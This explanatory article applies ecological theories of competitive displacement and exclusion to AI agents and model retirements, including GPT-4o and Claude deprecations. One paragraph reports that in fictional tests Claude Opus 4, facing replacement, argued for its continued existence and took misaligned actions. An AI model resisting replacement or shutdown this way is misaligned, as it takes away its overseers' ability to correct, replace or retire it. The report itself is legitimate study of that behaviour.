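# Competitive displacement among AI agents of differing capability

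## What it means for one AI agent to displace another

Competitive displacement among AI agents happens when one kind of agent loses work, money, computing power or influence to a rival kind, and dwindles or disappears as a result. An AI agent is a model (a trained system, such as one version of a large language model) together with the instructions, tools, memory and budget it needs to act on a task. Ecologists use the same term for species. *Effects of the removal or reduction in density of the malaria mosquito* applies it to a species whose competitive advantage lets it dominate a habitat and restrict or push out others. The idea also applies to AI agents because they now offer their services on marketplaces where a buyer can try several and switch.

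In a hypothetical marketplace that posts 1,000 translation jobs a day, two AI agents, A and B, each do 500. A's owner improves it, some buyers switch from B to A, and a month later A does 800 jobs a day and B does 200. B's owner pays for computing power out of B's earnings, so the owner now runs 8 copies of B instead of 20.

### Three conditions

A has displaced B if three things hold:

1. A and B need the same limited resource.
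2. What one kind gains reduces what the other can get.
3. The losing kind's numbers or activity fall as a result.

The second condition rules out some cases in which an agent's share of the work falls. Suppose the marketplace grows so fast that neither agent can keep up with the jobs on offer, and A goes from 500 jobs a day to 4,000 while B goes from 500 to 1,000. B's share has dropped from a half to a fifth, but B has twice as much work as before and has lost none to A. A falling share is evidence of displacement only when the total number of jobs is fixed or nearly so.

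*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which real language models competed for a fixed number of queries. Ten simulated users chose which model should answer each of a series of factual questions, and each user's preference shifted according to whether the answer was correct. Six models competed for the first 500 questions. Qwen3, the strongest of the seven on the benchmark, then entered for another 500 and took 36% of them. DeepSeek V3.2's share fell from 21.0% to 11.6%, and Grok 4.1's fell from 13.8% to 4.4%. Kimi K2.5 was not displaced, since its share was 29.4% both before and after Qwen3 entered.

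The hardest part of the definition to establish is "as a result." In a second scenario, Kim and colleagues introduced DeepSeek V3.2 late, when Qwen3 already held 51.6% of the market. DeepSeek took 12%, and the four weakest incumbents lost a combined 19.2 percentage points. But Qwen3's share also rose, to 57.8%, so about a third of those losses went to an incumbent rather than the new entrant. Before-and-after shares can't show whether DeepSeek or Qwen3 displaced Grok, especially when shares over short windows swung close to zero and back. A better test would compare the same market with and without the suspected rival.

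Ecologists have a version of that test. When a dominant species declines, the species it had held down may recover, which they call competitive release. For the translators, the equivalent test is to take A offline for a week and see whether B's jobs come back. If they don't, B lost them because of some other problem it had.

All of this can happen even if B is a good translator. *Does Temperature-Mediated Reproductive Success Drive the Direction of Species Displacement* concerns two species of leafminer fly, crop pests that have repeatedly displaced each other from new territory. Each species reproduced at far above the replacement rate when alone, across the temperatures in the experiment, but the two severely held each other back when kept together. Likewise, an agent that could cover its costs with no competitors on a marketplace can fail when there are many.

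Displacement doesn't have to end with the loser at zero, which is the extreme case called competitive exclusion. *Niche comparison among two invasive leafminer species and their parasitoid Opius biroi* cites a survey of 193 pairs of plant-eating insects in which 76% competed, but large-scale exclusion occurred in only 11% of sap-sucking species and 3% of chewing ones. These rates can't be applied to software agents, but the gap is a reason not to read every decline as a coming extinction. The loser may also move. Fruit flies that meet an invader sometimes shift to higher ground or to different fruit, according to *Competition*, a review of invasive fruit flies, which counts those shifts as displacement too. If agent B gives up on web shops and finds steady work in patents, agent A has displaced it from one niche (a set of tasks, prices and conditions under which an agent can keep going),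 though B's total activity may hardly change. A claim that A displaced B therefore needs to name the pool of work.

A newcomer can also enter without displacing an incumbent. *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition* reports that in bacteria, weak competition for resources lets a new strain establish itself, but removing the resident strain takes strong interference, such as producing a toxin against it. It is unclear whether AI agents need similar interference to displace each other, since a translation agent can lose all its buyers to a rival that never interferes with it directly.

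### What it is that loses

"B" is several things at once, and they don't stand or fall together.

The smallest is the running copy, a single process working through a batch of documents. B's owner can shut down twelve copies on Monday and restart them on Friday, because software costs next to nothing to copy (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, *The Coasean Singularity?*). The number of copies also isn't a reliable measure of work done, since one agent can hold many jobs at once. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated a gig market and raised the limit on how many jobs an agent could take per round. The agents with the best reputations then captured a disproportionate share of the jobs.

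Buyers hire an agent, which is more than the model inside it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, compare the model to a brain, which makes behaviour possible without determining it. Chiu and colleagues found that agents given additional prompts to assess their own skills, watch their competitors and plan ahead won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts on the same model. One agent could therefore displace another that runs on the same model, and the company that sells the model might see no change in its sales.

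Conversely, an agent can keep its place while the model behind it is replaced. Suppose B's owner, tired of losing jobs, replaces B's model with a newer one, perhaps the same model A uses. B keeps its name, customers, ratings and glossary of each client's preferred terms. As far as the customers can tell, B got better. The old model has lost its last translation work and may have no other work. Competition from A prompted the swap, but it was a deliberate replacement by someone with authority over both models.

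Displacement can also affect a line of descendants, such as B's first version, its second, and the offshoot for legal texts. A line can continue even though each of its members is eventually retired. It can also end while its owner stays in business. This happened with web browsers, an example that *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses to illustrate evolution outside biology. Users left Internet Explorer, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Microsoft turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, Google's rival browser.

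Firms differ in how much they depend on any one model. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish companies that build their own large models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from companies that customise other firms' models, such as Harvey and Sierra. A customiser can change supplier when a better model appears, whereas a builder has sunk high fixed costs into training and stands to lose more if its model is displaced. But the builder may not care whether A or B wins so long as both are its customers.

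Philosophers of biology face a similar problem when they ask what natural selection acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes the replicator, which makes copies of itself, from the interactor, which interacts as a whole with its environment and so determines which copies get made. Among AI agents, the closest thing to replicators are weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and prompts, although someone else usually copies them. The running agent, which bids for jobs, is the interactor.

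### What they compete for

Agents compete most obviously for paid tasks, and the number of those tasks can grow. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make projects possible that nobody would have attempted at human prices. If A's low price attracts shop owners who never paid for translation before, part of A's growth is new work, and only the rest is taken from B.

The supply of computing power is harder to expand in the short run. Copying an agent is nearly free, so hardware limits how many copies can work at once. Agents that never bid for the same job can therefore still compete for hardware. If chips are scarce, a boom in video-editing agents can raise the price B's owner pays for computing until B no longer covers its costs.

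Money connects the rest: B's earnings pay for its computing power, its improvements and its advertising, so a loss of tasks this month can weaken B in every other contest next month. (Whether such losses actually compound is a separate matter.)

Users' attention is limited because people settle on agents they already know. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, users mostly chose based on past experience, with a little exploration. An agent that a user has stopped using gets few chances to show that it has improved. Attention may also be what the agent's owner ultimately sells, since Shahidi and colleagues think some providers will offer agents for free and make their money from advertising.

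The last is influence over other agents, where one agent's output shapes what others do. A publishing agent that needs a translator may consult one and ignore the rest. Many systems also use routers, programs that send each query to whichever model or agent seems most suitable. Kim and colleagues point out that routers learn from cost, speed and accuracy, so early results affect later traffic. If one router stopped sending queries to B, B could lose thousands of users even though none of them had chosen to switch.

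### Displacement without evolution

It is tempting to treat all this as evolution in miniature. The two processes overlap, but either can occur without the other.

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect survival and reproduction. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and said that it could be cultural rather than genetic. Translation agents can meet all three conditions. They vary in model, prompt, tools and price. Owners start more copies of whichever version brings in work, and a new copy of A inherits the weights and instructions of the old one.

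Hendrycks argues that AI systems easily meet the heredity condition, since it requires only that each generation resemble the last. Developers can customise an earlier agent, or agents can imitate one another. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because its developers reuse data and designs that worked before. Heredity may also occur outside the model, since B's successor might have entirely new weights and yet start from B's prompts, glossary and stored notes. This is one reason Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk assessments to examine the whole system around a model. B also acquired its glossary on the job, and organisms can't ordinarily pass on acquired traits. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists this kind of inheritance among the ways evolvable AI would differ from living things.

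Displacement requires less than evolution by natural selection does. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers a population in which individuals of type B die of disease faster than those of type A while nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he largely agrees with the intuitive view that such culling is at most a part of evolution by natural selection. Competition between AI agents could have the same effect as the disease. Suppose twenty copies of agent A and twenty of agent B share a fixed stock of jobs, no one starts any new copies, and the B copies run out of money one after another because the A copies get to the jobs first. A has then completely displaced B, even though heredity played no part.

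In the other direction, selection can run without competition. Lewontin's own example is two strains of bacteria growing in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one divides faster it becomes the commoner type, which is natural selection, though neither strain deprives the other of anything. (This is the marketplace with more jobs than anyone can handle.)

One can expect A to take B's customers while doubting that AI systems evolve or soon will. Hendrycks claims that successive versions already inherit from each other. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, make a more demanding forecast, that AI systems whose components and learning rules themselves undergo Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge".

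### Capability and fitness

So far A has won because its owner "improved" it, which could mean raising either its capability or its fitness. Capability is how well an agent performs tasks, measured without regard to its cost or its rivals. A panel of bilingual judges could measure it for A and B by scoring their work on a test set of documents. Fitness is the rate at which people or other systems keep, copy or give resources to a kind of agent in a particular environment, so testing A alone cannot measure it.

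Fitness depends partly on how quickly a type reproduces, which a capability score doesn't measure. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A splits every day and type B every second day. Each individual leaves the same number of offspring, but after four days one A has become sixteen and one B has become four. Two equally skilled agents could diverge in the same way if one's owner reinvests earnings daily and the other's does so monthly.

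Hendrycks, who defines an AI system's fitness as its degree of propagation, observes that a product can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful. For example, few people who buy a translation into Finnish can read Finnish, so most can't judge its quality themselves. Fitness can also depend on which other agents are present. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that one type of agent does especially well against another particular type, which would influence which agents firms build and deploy.

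Even where price and appearances play no role, a more capable agent may not get more use. In the first simulation of Kim and colleagues, users responded only to correct answers. Llama 3.3 had almost twice GPT-OSS's benchmark score, 27.7 against 14.4. After Qwen3 arrived, Llama answered 28 of the 500 queries and GPT-OSS answered 32. The counts are too small to rank the two, but Llama's large lead in capability gave it no visible advantage in use.

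Keeping the terms apart also avoids a tautology. If "fitter" only means "spreads faster", then saying that the fitter agent displaces its rival tells us very little. People who say the best AI will win usually mean that the more capable agent is the fitter one, and that claim could be false. For A and B, its truth depends on whether buyers can recognise a better translation, will pay what it costs to produce, and would leave a translator they already know to get it.

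## How displacement differs from a decision to replace a system

Agent B lost jobs because buyers gradually switched to A, whereas the old model inside B lost its work because B's owner chose another model. Different people could therefore have prevented each outcome. Someone who saw only the usage figures might not be able to tell the two cases apart, since in both an older system is used less as a newer one takes over.

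### Three ways to lose a place

Suppose the translation marketplace has no copies of B left by the end of the year. Perhaps buyers tried A, liked it, and moved their jobs to it a few at a time until B's earnings no longer covered the cost of its computing power. That is competitive displacement through many separate contests.

Alternatively, one company may have bought both agents, and a manager may have shut B down to save the cost of running two. This would be deliberate replacement, in which someone with authority over both systems removes one and installs the other. B could have been winning more jobs than A when the manager shut it down.

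B might also have been replaced because the marketplace began to require every translator to keep records of its work for five years, and B's software couldn't do that. This is institutional substitution, where a rule, standard or procedure requires the replacement, though the people who wrote it may not have known about B.

| | Competitive displacement | Deliberate replacement | Institutional substitution |
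|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Many buyers or programs, each about its own job | An owner or manager with authority over both systems | Whoever writes the rule and whoever applies it |
| Information used | Price and quality as each buyer sees them | Test scores, usage, running costs, plans for the next model | Whether the system meets the rule's criteria |
| Must the loser have lost a contest? | Yes, usually many | No | No |
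| What reversal takes | Winning buyers back one by one | A new decision by the owner | A change to the rule, or an exemption |
| Who answers for it | No one person | The owner | The body that made the rule |

In any of these histories, B could run again next year if someone kept its weights, but its customers are harder to keep. If the manager shut B down on Friday and restored it on Monday, most of them would still be there. If B returned after a slow displacement, its customers would already have left and have a working arrangement with A.

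The manager can also explain why B was replaced, and customers know whom to complain to. A buyer who moved one job to A can explain only why they moved that job.

### A counterfactual test

Real cases often contain both a lost contest and an order to remove the loser. Two questions help to separate them:

1. Would the system have declined if no authority had ordered its removal?
2. Would it have survived had the rival been absent?

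If the answer to both is yes, the rival displaced the system, and any later removal order only removed what remained. If the system would have kept its place had either the order or the rival been absent, then an authority removed it to make room for the rival. That is deliberate replacement, or institutional substitution if the authority was applying a rule.

The rival may also make no difference. If a system would have declined with neither an order nor a rival, it failed on its own, perhaps because demand for its work fell. If only the order caused the decline, but the authority would have issued it even without a rival, the authority had some other reason, such as a safety fault.

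The questions need to specify a date, because almost every model declines eventually. They also need to specify which rival is imagined absent, since the weaker models in Kim and colleagues' simulation could have lost ground to either Qwen3 or DeepSeek. A decline can also have both causes, with competition accounting for most of it and an order to replace the system accounting for the rest.

Taking the rival offline for a while would help answer the second question. The first is harder to test because an owner who wants a system gone rarely leaves it running to see what would have happened. OpenAI unintentionally came close to running that experiment with GPT-4o.

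### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 reached it, with no notice period. Existing GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. GPT-4o's traffic in those accounts therefore fell to zero, whether or not users preferred GPT-5. This was deliberate replacement, since nothing suggests that users would have abandoned GPT-4o overnight, and OpenAI could not have moved them without a successor.

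Many users objected. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and describes users who had grown attached to the model's effusive praise. By 12 August GPT-4o was available again to all paying users, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. GPT-4o and its successors now had to compete for the same users, and Altman said OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to support GPT-4o.

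GPT-4o had competed with newer models for less than six months when OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had also used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and better at creative work, so the newer models had some of the qualities that had kept people using GPT-4o.

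The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that users had already left GPT-4o before OpenAI retired it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, while the percentage appears to cover all users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. GPT-4o was also no longer the default. Altman reported, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that before GPT-5 only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) on a given day. Willison took this as a sign of how few people had ever used the menu to move up from GPT-4o. So being the default had probably kept people on GPT-4o in 2025 when more capable models were available, and GPT-5 probably gained the same advantage over GPT-4o when it became the default.

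The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 was therefore partly displacement and partly a decision. Most users had already left the model, under conditions that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI then withdrew it from the rest, who might otherwise have kept using it for years. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that some business and education customers kept the model inside their custom assistants until 3 April.

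GPT-4o has remained available for longer in OpenAI's API, which developers use to build the company's models into their own software. That access is due to end on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require faster removal, and it has not said that either applied here.

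Developers may well have been leaving anyway. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, which concerned the removal of one GPT-4o variant, argued that GPT-5.1 was more capable at a lower or comparable price. But OpenAI has published no API usage figures to go with the shutdown date, so the first question of the test can't be answered yet. Figures from the final months wouldn't answer it either, because announcing a model's shutdown drives its customers away. OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that even before such an announcement, the company tags some models "legacy" to signal that developers should probably move. A fair answer would need figures from before the first such signal.

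### Retirement to free computing power

OpenAI has since retired models faster and with less explanation. It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding product Codex on 14 October 2026. The notice, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, gives neither a reason nor a usage figure, so we can't tell from it whether users were already leaving the model. GPT-5.5 remains available in the API, and OpenAI still uses it in Rosalind Discovery, a product for life scientists.

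OpenAI gave more of an explanation in May 2026, when it announced that it would retire o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. It cited their "limited usage" and its wish to serve newer models better. Only paying users could reach the two models, and only through their settings, so OpenAI had partly caused the low usage itself. The second reason would apply even to a model with many loyal users.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in *Model deprecations* that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". The cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Old and new Claude models thus compete for the same hardware, and capacity used by one is unavailable to the other, which meets two of the conditions for displacement. But a planner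 at Anthropic allocates the hardware. An old model can lose its place even if customers would keep paying for it, because the company expects to do more with the capacity elsewhere.

The retirement dates also suggest planning. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had removed from its API seven models whose version names carry dates from October 2024 to September 2025. It removed each one twelve to sixteen months after the date in its name. The most recent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 November, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to be retired on 22 January 2027. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for every active model. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, will stay available until at least September 2027, regardless of how competing models perform.

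Regular retirement dates don't rule out displacement, since customers might also leave at a regular pace as each new model arrives. Without usage figures, though, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic deliberately replaced the older models because of the newer ones. Without the order to retire them, the older models would have kept serving anyone who still wanted them, but Anthropic's stated reason for that order depends on the newer models existing.

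A retired model needn't disappear. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available after formally retiring it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can request access. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for its character and because users and researchers were fond of it, while newer and more capable models followed the ordinary retirement schedule. A model can also be retired on one platform and still available on another, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their platforms.

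### When a router moves the work

The automatic routing that GPT-5 also brought to ChatGPT is a borderline case. GPT-5 was a network of models, some weaker and cheaper, others stronger and more expensive, although Fortune (2025) reported that many users took it for a single model. For each query, a router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools required and any explicit request to think hard, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct.

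The models therefore compete for each query, and the router chooses between them largely from the results of earlier competitions. No manager decides which model answers a particular query, but OpenAI built the router, owns all the models, and can change the results for every user at once. The day after the launch, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Altman wrote that the switching system had broken for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Presumably the stronger models received fewer queries than they should have, although none of the models had changed. Altman added that OpenAI was adjusting the boundary at which the router chose one model over another.

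According to Altman's figures from that first week, daily use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Some of the increase may have come from people choosing a reasoning model themselves rather than from the router.

The test is easier to apply here if we separate changes to the router's rule from changes in the models. If a cheap model loses queries under a fixed rule because a rival has started to answer them better, the rival has displaced it. But when the models stay the same and the operator gives cost more weight in the rule, so that queries move from the strong model to the cheap one, that is deliberate replacement, even though a program carries it out query by query.

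Continuous training blurs the line, because the rule itself changes in response to results and nobody approves each change. This seems closer to displacement, but within limits that the operator chose and has to answer for. An independent router that chose among several companies' models would have less authority than OpenAI's, since it couldn't retire any of them, and a model it ignored could look for work elsewhere. (Routing can also keep weaker models in work, by sending them the easy queries.)

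### Rules, hired models and artificial selection

Suppose a regulator bars agent B because it leaked confidential documents. B would have kept its customers without the order, and the regulator would have issued the order even if A had never existed. A may take over all of B's work afterward, but it didn't displace B. Suppose instead that the regulator requires translators to come within two percentage points of the best available accuracy. Each improvement in A then raises the required accuracy, and B can fall below it without getting any worse. Barring B under this rule is still institutional substitution, but A is one of the causes.

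Requirements can also keep an older model in use. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Terra from ChatGPT Work and Codex on 23 December 2026, except for workspaces whose computing must be done in the United Arab Emirates. The older model presumably stays for now because GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer model in the same line, doesn't support computing there.

The buyer can also be software, such as a publisher's agent that hires a translation agent for each book. If thousands of such agents come to prefer A to B, then A has displaced B. But suppose that 10,000 publishers all run copies of the same hiring agent with the same instructions, and its developer edits one line that makes them all stop hiring B on the same morning. B has lost 10,000 customers through one decision by the developer. These losses don't count as separate contests, because separate contests must be able to come out differently from one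 another.

Evolutionary algorithms fit the categories least well. An engineer keeps 100 candidate translators, scores them on a test set, deletes the worst 50, and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. Without better rivals, a deleted candidate would have stayed. Whether it would have declined without an order depends on what counts as an order. The engineer didn't single out that candidate but did give a standing instruction to delete the bottom half, and without that instruction no candidate would have been deleted. So the candidates displace one another inside a procedure that the engineer designed, can stop at any time, and is responsible for. This is a small version of the breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying. Displacement can therefore take place under close human control.

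### Do buyers decide?

One could object that all market displacement is deliberate. Each buyer compared A with B and chose A, so B's disappearance is the sum of deliberate acts, and it seems odd to say that nobody decided it.

The usual reply is that no buyer chose the result for the whole population. Suppose 300 buyers each moved one daily translation job from B to A because A was slightly cheaper. None of them decided that B should shut down twelve copies, and some might have paid a little to prevent it, since A's owner could set prices freely if A were the only translator left in the marketplace. But no single buyer could have saved B by staying, so even those who wanted B to survive had little reason to stay.

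The reply works best when buyers are many, small and independent. A buyer who accounts for half of B's income knows roughly what leaving will do, and is in much the same position as an owner with authority over both systems. The reply is also weaker when buyers know that their usage is being counted. Once Altman had said that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed, anyone who read his post could treat each conversation with the model as a small vote to keep it. No single user could decide the outcome, but users could have organised more easily than B's scattered customers could.

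Someone may still be responsible for an outcome nobody chose. The marketplace's operator sets the fees, the search ranking and the defaults, and may be able to foresee B's collapse months ahead. The operator didn't order B's removal, but could be blamed for arranging the contests badly.

### What could have prevented the outcome

Someone who wants to save a system can use the label to decide where to apply pressure. If the replacement is deliberate, it makes sense to appeal to the person who decides. Users of GPT-4o did so in August 2025 and had their model back within about a day. Owners can also commit in advance to notice periods and to preserving weights, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done to differing degrees. The remedy for institutional substitution is to change the rule or get an exemption.

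These remedies do little for an agent whose customers have left. A law forcing OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT after February 2026 would have preserved access for the 0.1% of users still choosing it, but it would not have brought anyone else back. Restoring a displaced agent requires changing the conditions of competition, for example by making the agent the default again, paying part of its computing costs, or making it easier for buyers to switch back.

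A model threatened with replacement might try to influence whoever makes the decision. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and that it took "concerning misaligned" actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic has responded partly by training models to react better to such situations and partly by making retirement less threatening, including by interviewing models about their preferences. Neither measure has an obvious counterpart when an agent loses customers one at a time, because there is no single decision to make less threatening.

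When a system faces both displacement and a decision to replace it, each needs its own remedy. By early 2026, GPT-4o's admirers would have had to persuade OpenAI to keep offering the model and persuade other users to choose it.

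## How a small advantage can end in exclusion

Suppose agent A is only slightly better than agent B at winning work, so A's owner adds copies a little faster than B's owner does. If nobody orders B removed, its survival depends on the cumulative effect of this small difference.

Let N₁ be the number of copies of A and N₂ the number of copies of B, and let them grow continuously at rates r₁ and r₂ a week. After t weeks the ratio between them is

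N₁(t) / N₂(t) = [N₁(0) / N₂(0)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)t)

where exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the two rates matters. B may be growing too, but as long as A grows faster, B's share of the total heads toward zero.

If A starts with 1% of all copies, the ratio of A to B is 1 to 99. For A to reach 99%, the ratio has to rise to 99 to 1, a 9,801-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so the time in weeks is 9.19 divided by A's weekly advantage. With an advantage of 10% a week (r₁ − r₂ = 0.10), A takes about 92 weeks. With an advantage of 1%, it takes about 919 weeks, or more than 17 years.

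The change is hard to see at first. With the 10% advantage, A takes 24 weeks to grow from 1% to 10%, another 44 to reach 90%, and a further 24 to reach 99%. After five months, B's owner could reasonably conclude from the figures that A was a minor competitor.

A limit on the total doesn't save B if it affects both kinds equally. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a bank that pays one depositor 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each depositor holds. Taking the money this way doesn't change the ratio between the accounts, so the better-paid depositor eventually ends up with all the money. Hardin was thinking of geological time. If the depositors start with equal savings and the bank pays interest once a year, the better-paid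 one needs about 47,000 years to own 99% of the total.

### When each kind limits the other

The bank's confiscations treat the two depositors alike, but competitors for work can affect each other unequally. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed equations for this in the 1920s and 1930s, and ecologists still use them. *Resource competition and technological diversity* describes their use for competing technologies as well as species. For two kinds, a common form is

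dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂)

The left side of each equation is the speed at which that kind's numbers change. The symbol r₁ now means the growth rate of A when there is plenty of work for everyone. K₁ is A's carrying capacity, the number of copies of A that the marketplace could support without B. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one copy of B slows A's growth, compared with one more copy of A. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two copies of B slow A's growth as much as one more copy of A does. K₂ and α₂₁ are the same quantities for B.

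We can find out who wins by asking whether each kind can grow when it is rare, which ecologists call invasion. Suppose A fills the marketplace, so that N₁ equals K₁, and someone starts a single copy of B. With N₂ close to zero, B's growth rate per copy is

r₂ × (1 − α₂₁K₁ / K₂)

This is positive when K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. By the same reasoning, A can invade a marketplace full of B when K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂. Each agent either can or cannot invade the other's marketplace, so there are four possible outcomes. In every row of the table, the marketplace could support 100 copies of A alone or 80 copies of B alone, and only the competition coefficients differ.

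| α₁₂ (effect of B on A) | α₂₁ (effect of A on B) | Can A grow when rare? | Can B grow when rare? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No | A excludes B |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes | B excludes A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | No | No | Whichever is established first wins |

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in either condition. They affect how long the contest takes, but in three of the four cases they don't affect who wins. So A can grow faster than B in an empty marketplace and still lose to it.

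The test also works when these equations are only a rough description. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* notes that invasion analysis needs only the sign of the newcomer's growth rate when the resident is at equilibrium, not an accurate account of what happens afterward. *Incorporating the soil environment and microbial community into plant competition theory* derives the same four outcomes for plants that affect each other through soil microbes or fallen litter. An experimenter could apply the test to AI agents by putting a few copies of the newcomer into a marketplace full of the incumbent, doing the reverse in a second marketplace, and measuring whether each small group grows.

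### When the first to arrive wins

In the last row of the table, the marketplace could support more copies of A than of B, perhaps because A is more capable and attracts more buyers. A still can't establish itself if B is already there. With 80 copies of B running, a few copies of A have a growth rate of r₁ × (1 − 120/100), which is negative, so their number falls.

This happens because each kind holds back its rival more than itself. Shared demand alone wouldn't produce that effect between two translators, but reputation might. Suppose buyers rank translators by the number of past reviews, so that every job B does pushes A further down the list. Exclusive contracts or file formats that only one agent can read could have the same effect.

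A can still win if it starts with enough copies. If both kinds have the same maximum growth rate, the equations in this example show that A takes over if it starts with more than half as many copies as B, and otherwise disappears. Against 80 copies of B, A would need more than 40. *Towards a mathematical understanding of invasion resistance in multispecies communities* calls this bistability, because the system has two stable end states and the starting shares determine which one it reaches. It is an instance of frequency dependence, where an agent's fitness changes with the mix of agents around it. A rich owner who can pay for enough copies can therefore enter a market that a poorer owner with an equally good agent can't.

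Besides having an advantage in numbers, the first arrival can change before its competitor arrives. *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations* reports an experiment with two species of flour beetle in which the estimated competition coefficients changed with the order of arrival. The earlier beetles had time to grow larger and so probably ate more, and their larvae may have eaten the latecomers' eggs. The paper inferred the coefficients from fitted equations, so it doesn't separate these explanations.

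*Character displacement or priority effects* models competitors that evolve during the contest. In its simulations, for some combinations of strong competition and nearly equal fertility, a second species could coexist with the first if it arrived at time 25 but died out if it arrived at time 50. B might gain similarly from a six-month head start, which it could use to build glossaries for its clients. A's owner would then face a stronger competitor than the one that launched, and testing each agent as it was at launch wouldn't reveal this.

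### Gause's experiments

The classic experiments on exclusion used *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause described growing two species, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, separately and together at 26°C. He renewed their medium every day to keep the food supply constant. Because *P. caudatum* is much larger, he compared the species by total volume rather than number of animals.

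On the smaller of two food rations, *P. aurelia* alone levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* alone at 64. When Gause doubled the food, the volumes rose to 195 and 137, which confirmed that food limited them. He then grew the two species together on the smaller ration. Both increased until the fifth day, when there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. He calculated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so the mixture was eating as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, almost exactly the 105 that the food could support. From then on, one species could increase only if the other decreased, and *P. caudatum* declined until it was gone.

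This result depended on Gause's sampling as well as on shared food. If we put his numbers into the test for invasion, *P. aurelia* can enter a full population of *P. caudatum* only if 105 is greater than 1.64 × 64, which is also 105. Neither species has an edge, so any mixture that uses up the food could in principle last forever. But Gause's sampling removed and destroyed a tenth of the population every day, and *P. aurelia* filled more than its share of the gap each time because it had the higher growth rate (1.12 a day against 0.79).

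The same should hold when agents compete for work. If buyers signed permanent contracts, a translation agent that was slightly better at winning new clients would gain nothing once every client was taken. Displacement can happen only if jobs are reopened to competition, and its speed depends on how often they are.

*gauseR* (Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) used modern software to refit the Lotka-Volterra equations to Gause's data on the two species, and the fitted curves matched the observations closely. Gause had needed to let the competition coefficients vary, because *P. caudatum* at first grew slightly better in the mixture than alone.

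The winner also depended on the conditions. In these experiments the medium contained a bacterium whose waste products inhibited *P. caudatum*. In later work without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* grew faster, while *P. aurelia* better tolerated the waste that both species produced. Gause concluded that *P. caudatum* would have the advantage where the outcome depended on using food quickly, and *P. aurelia* where it depended on resisting waste.

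### The competitive exclusion principle

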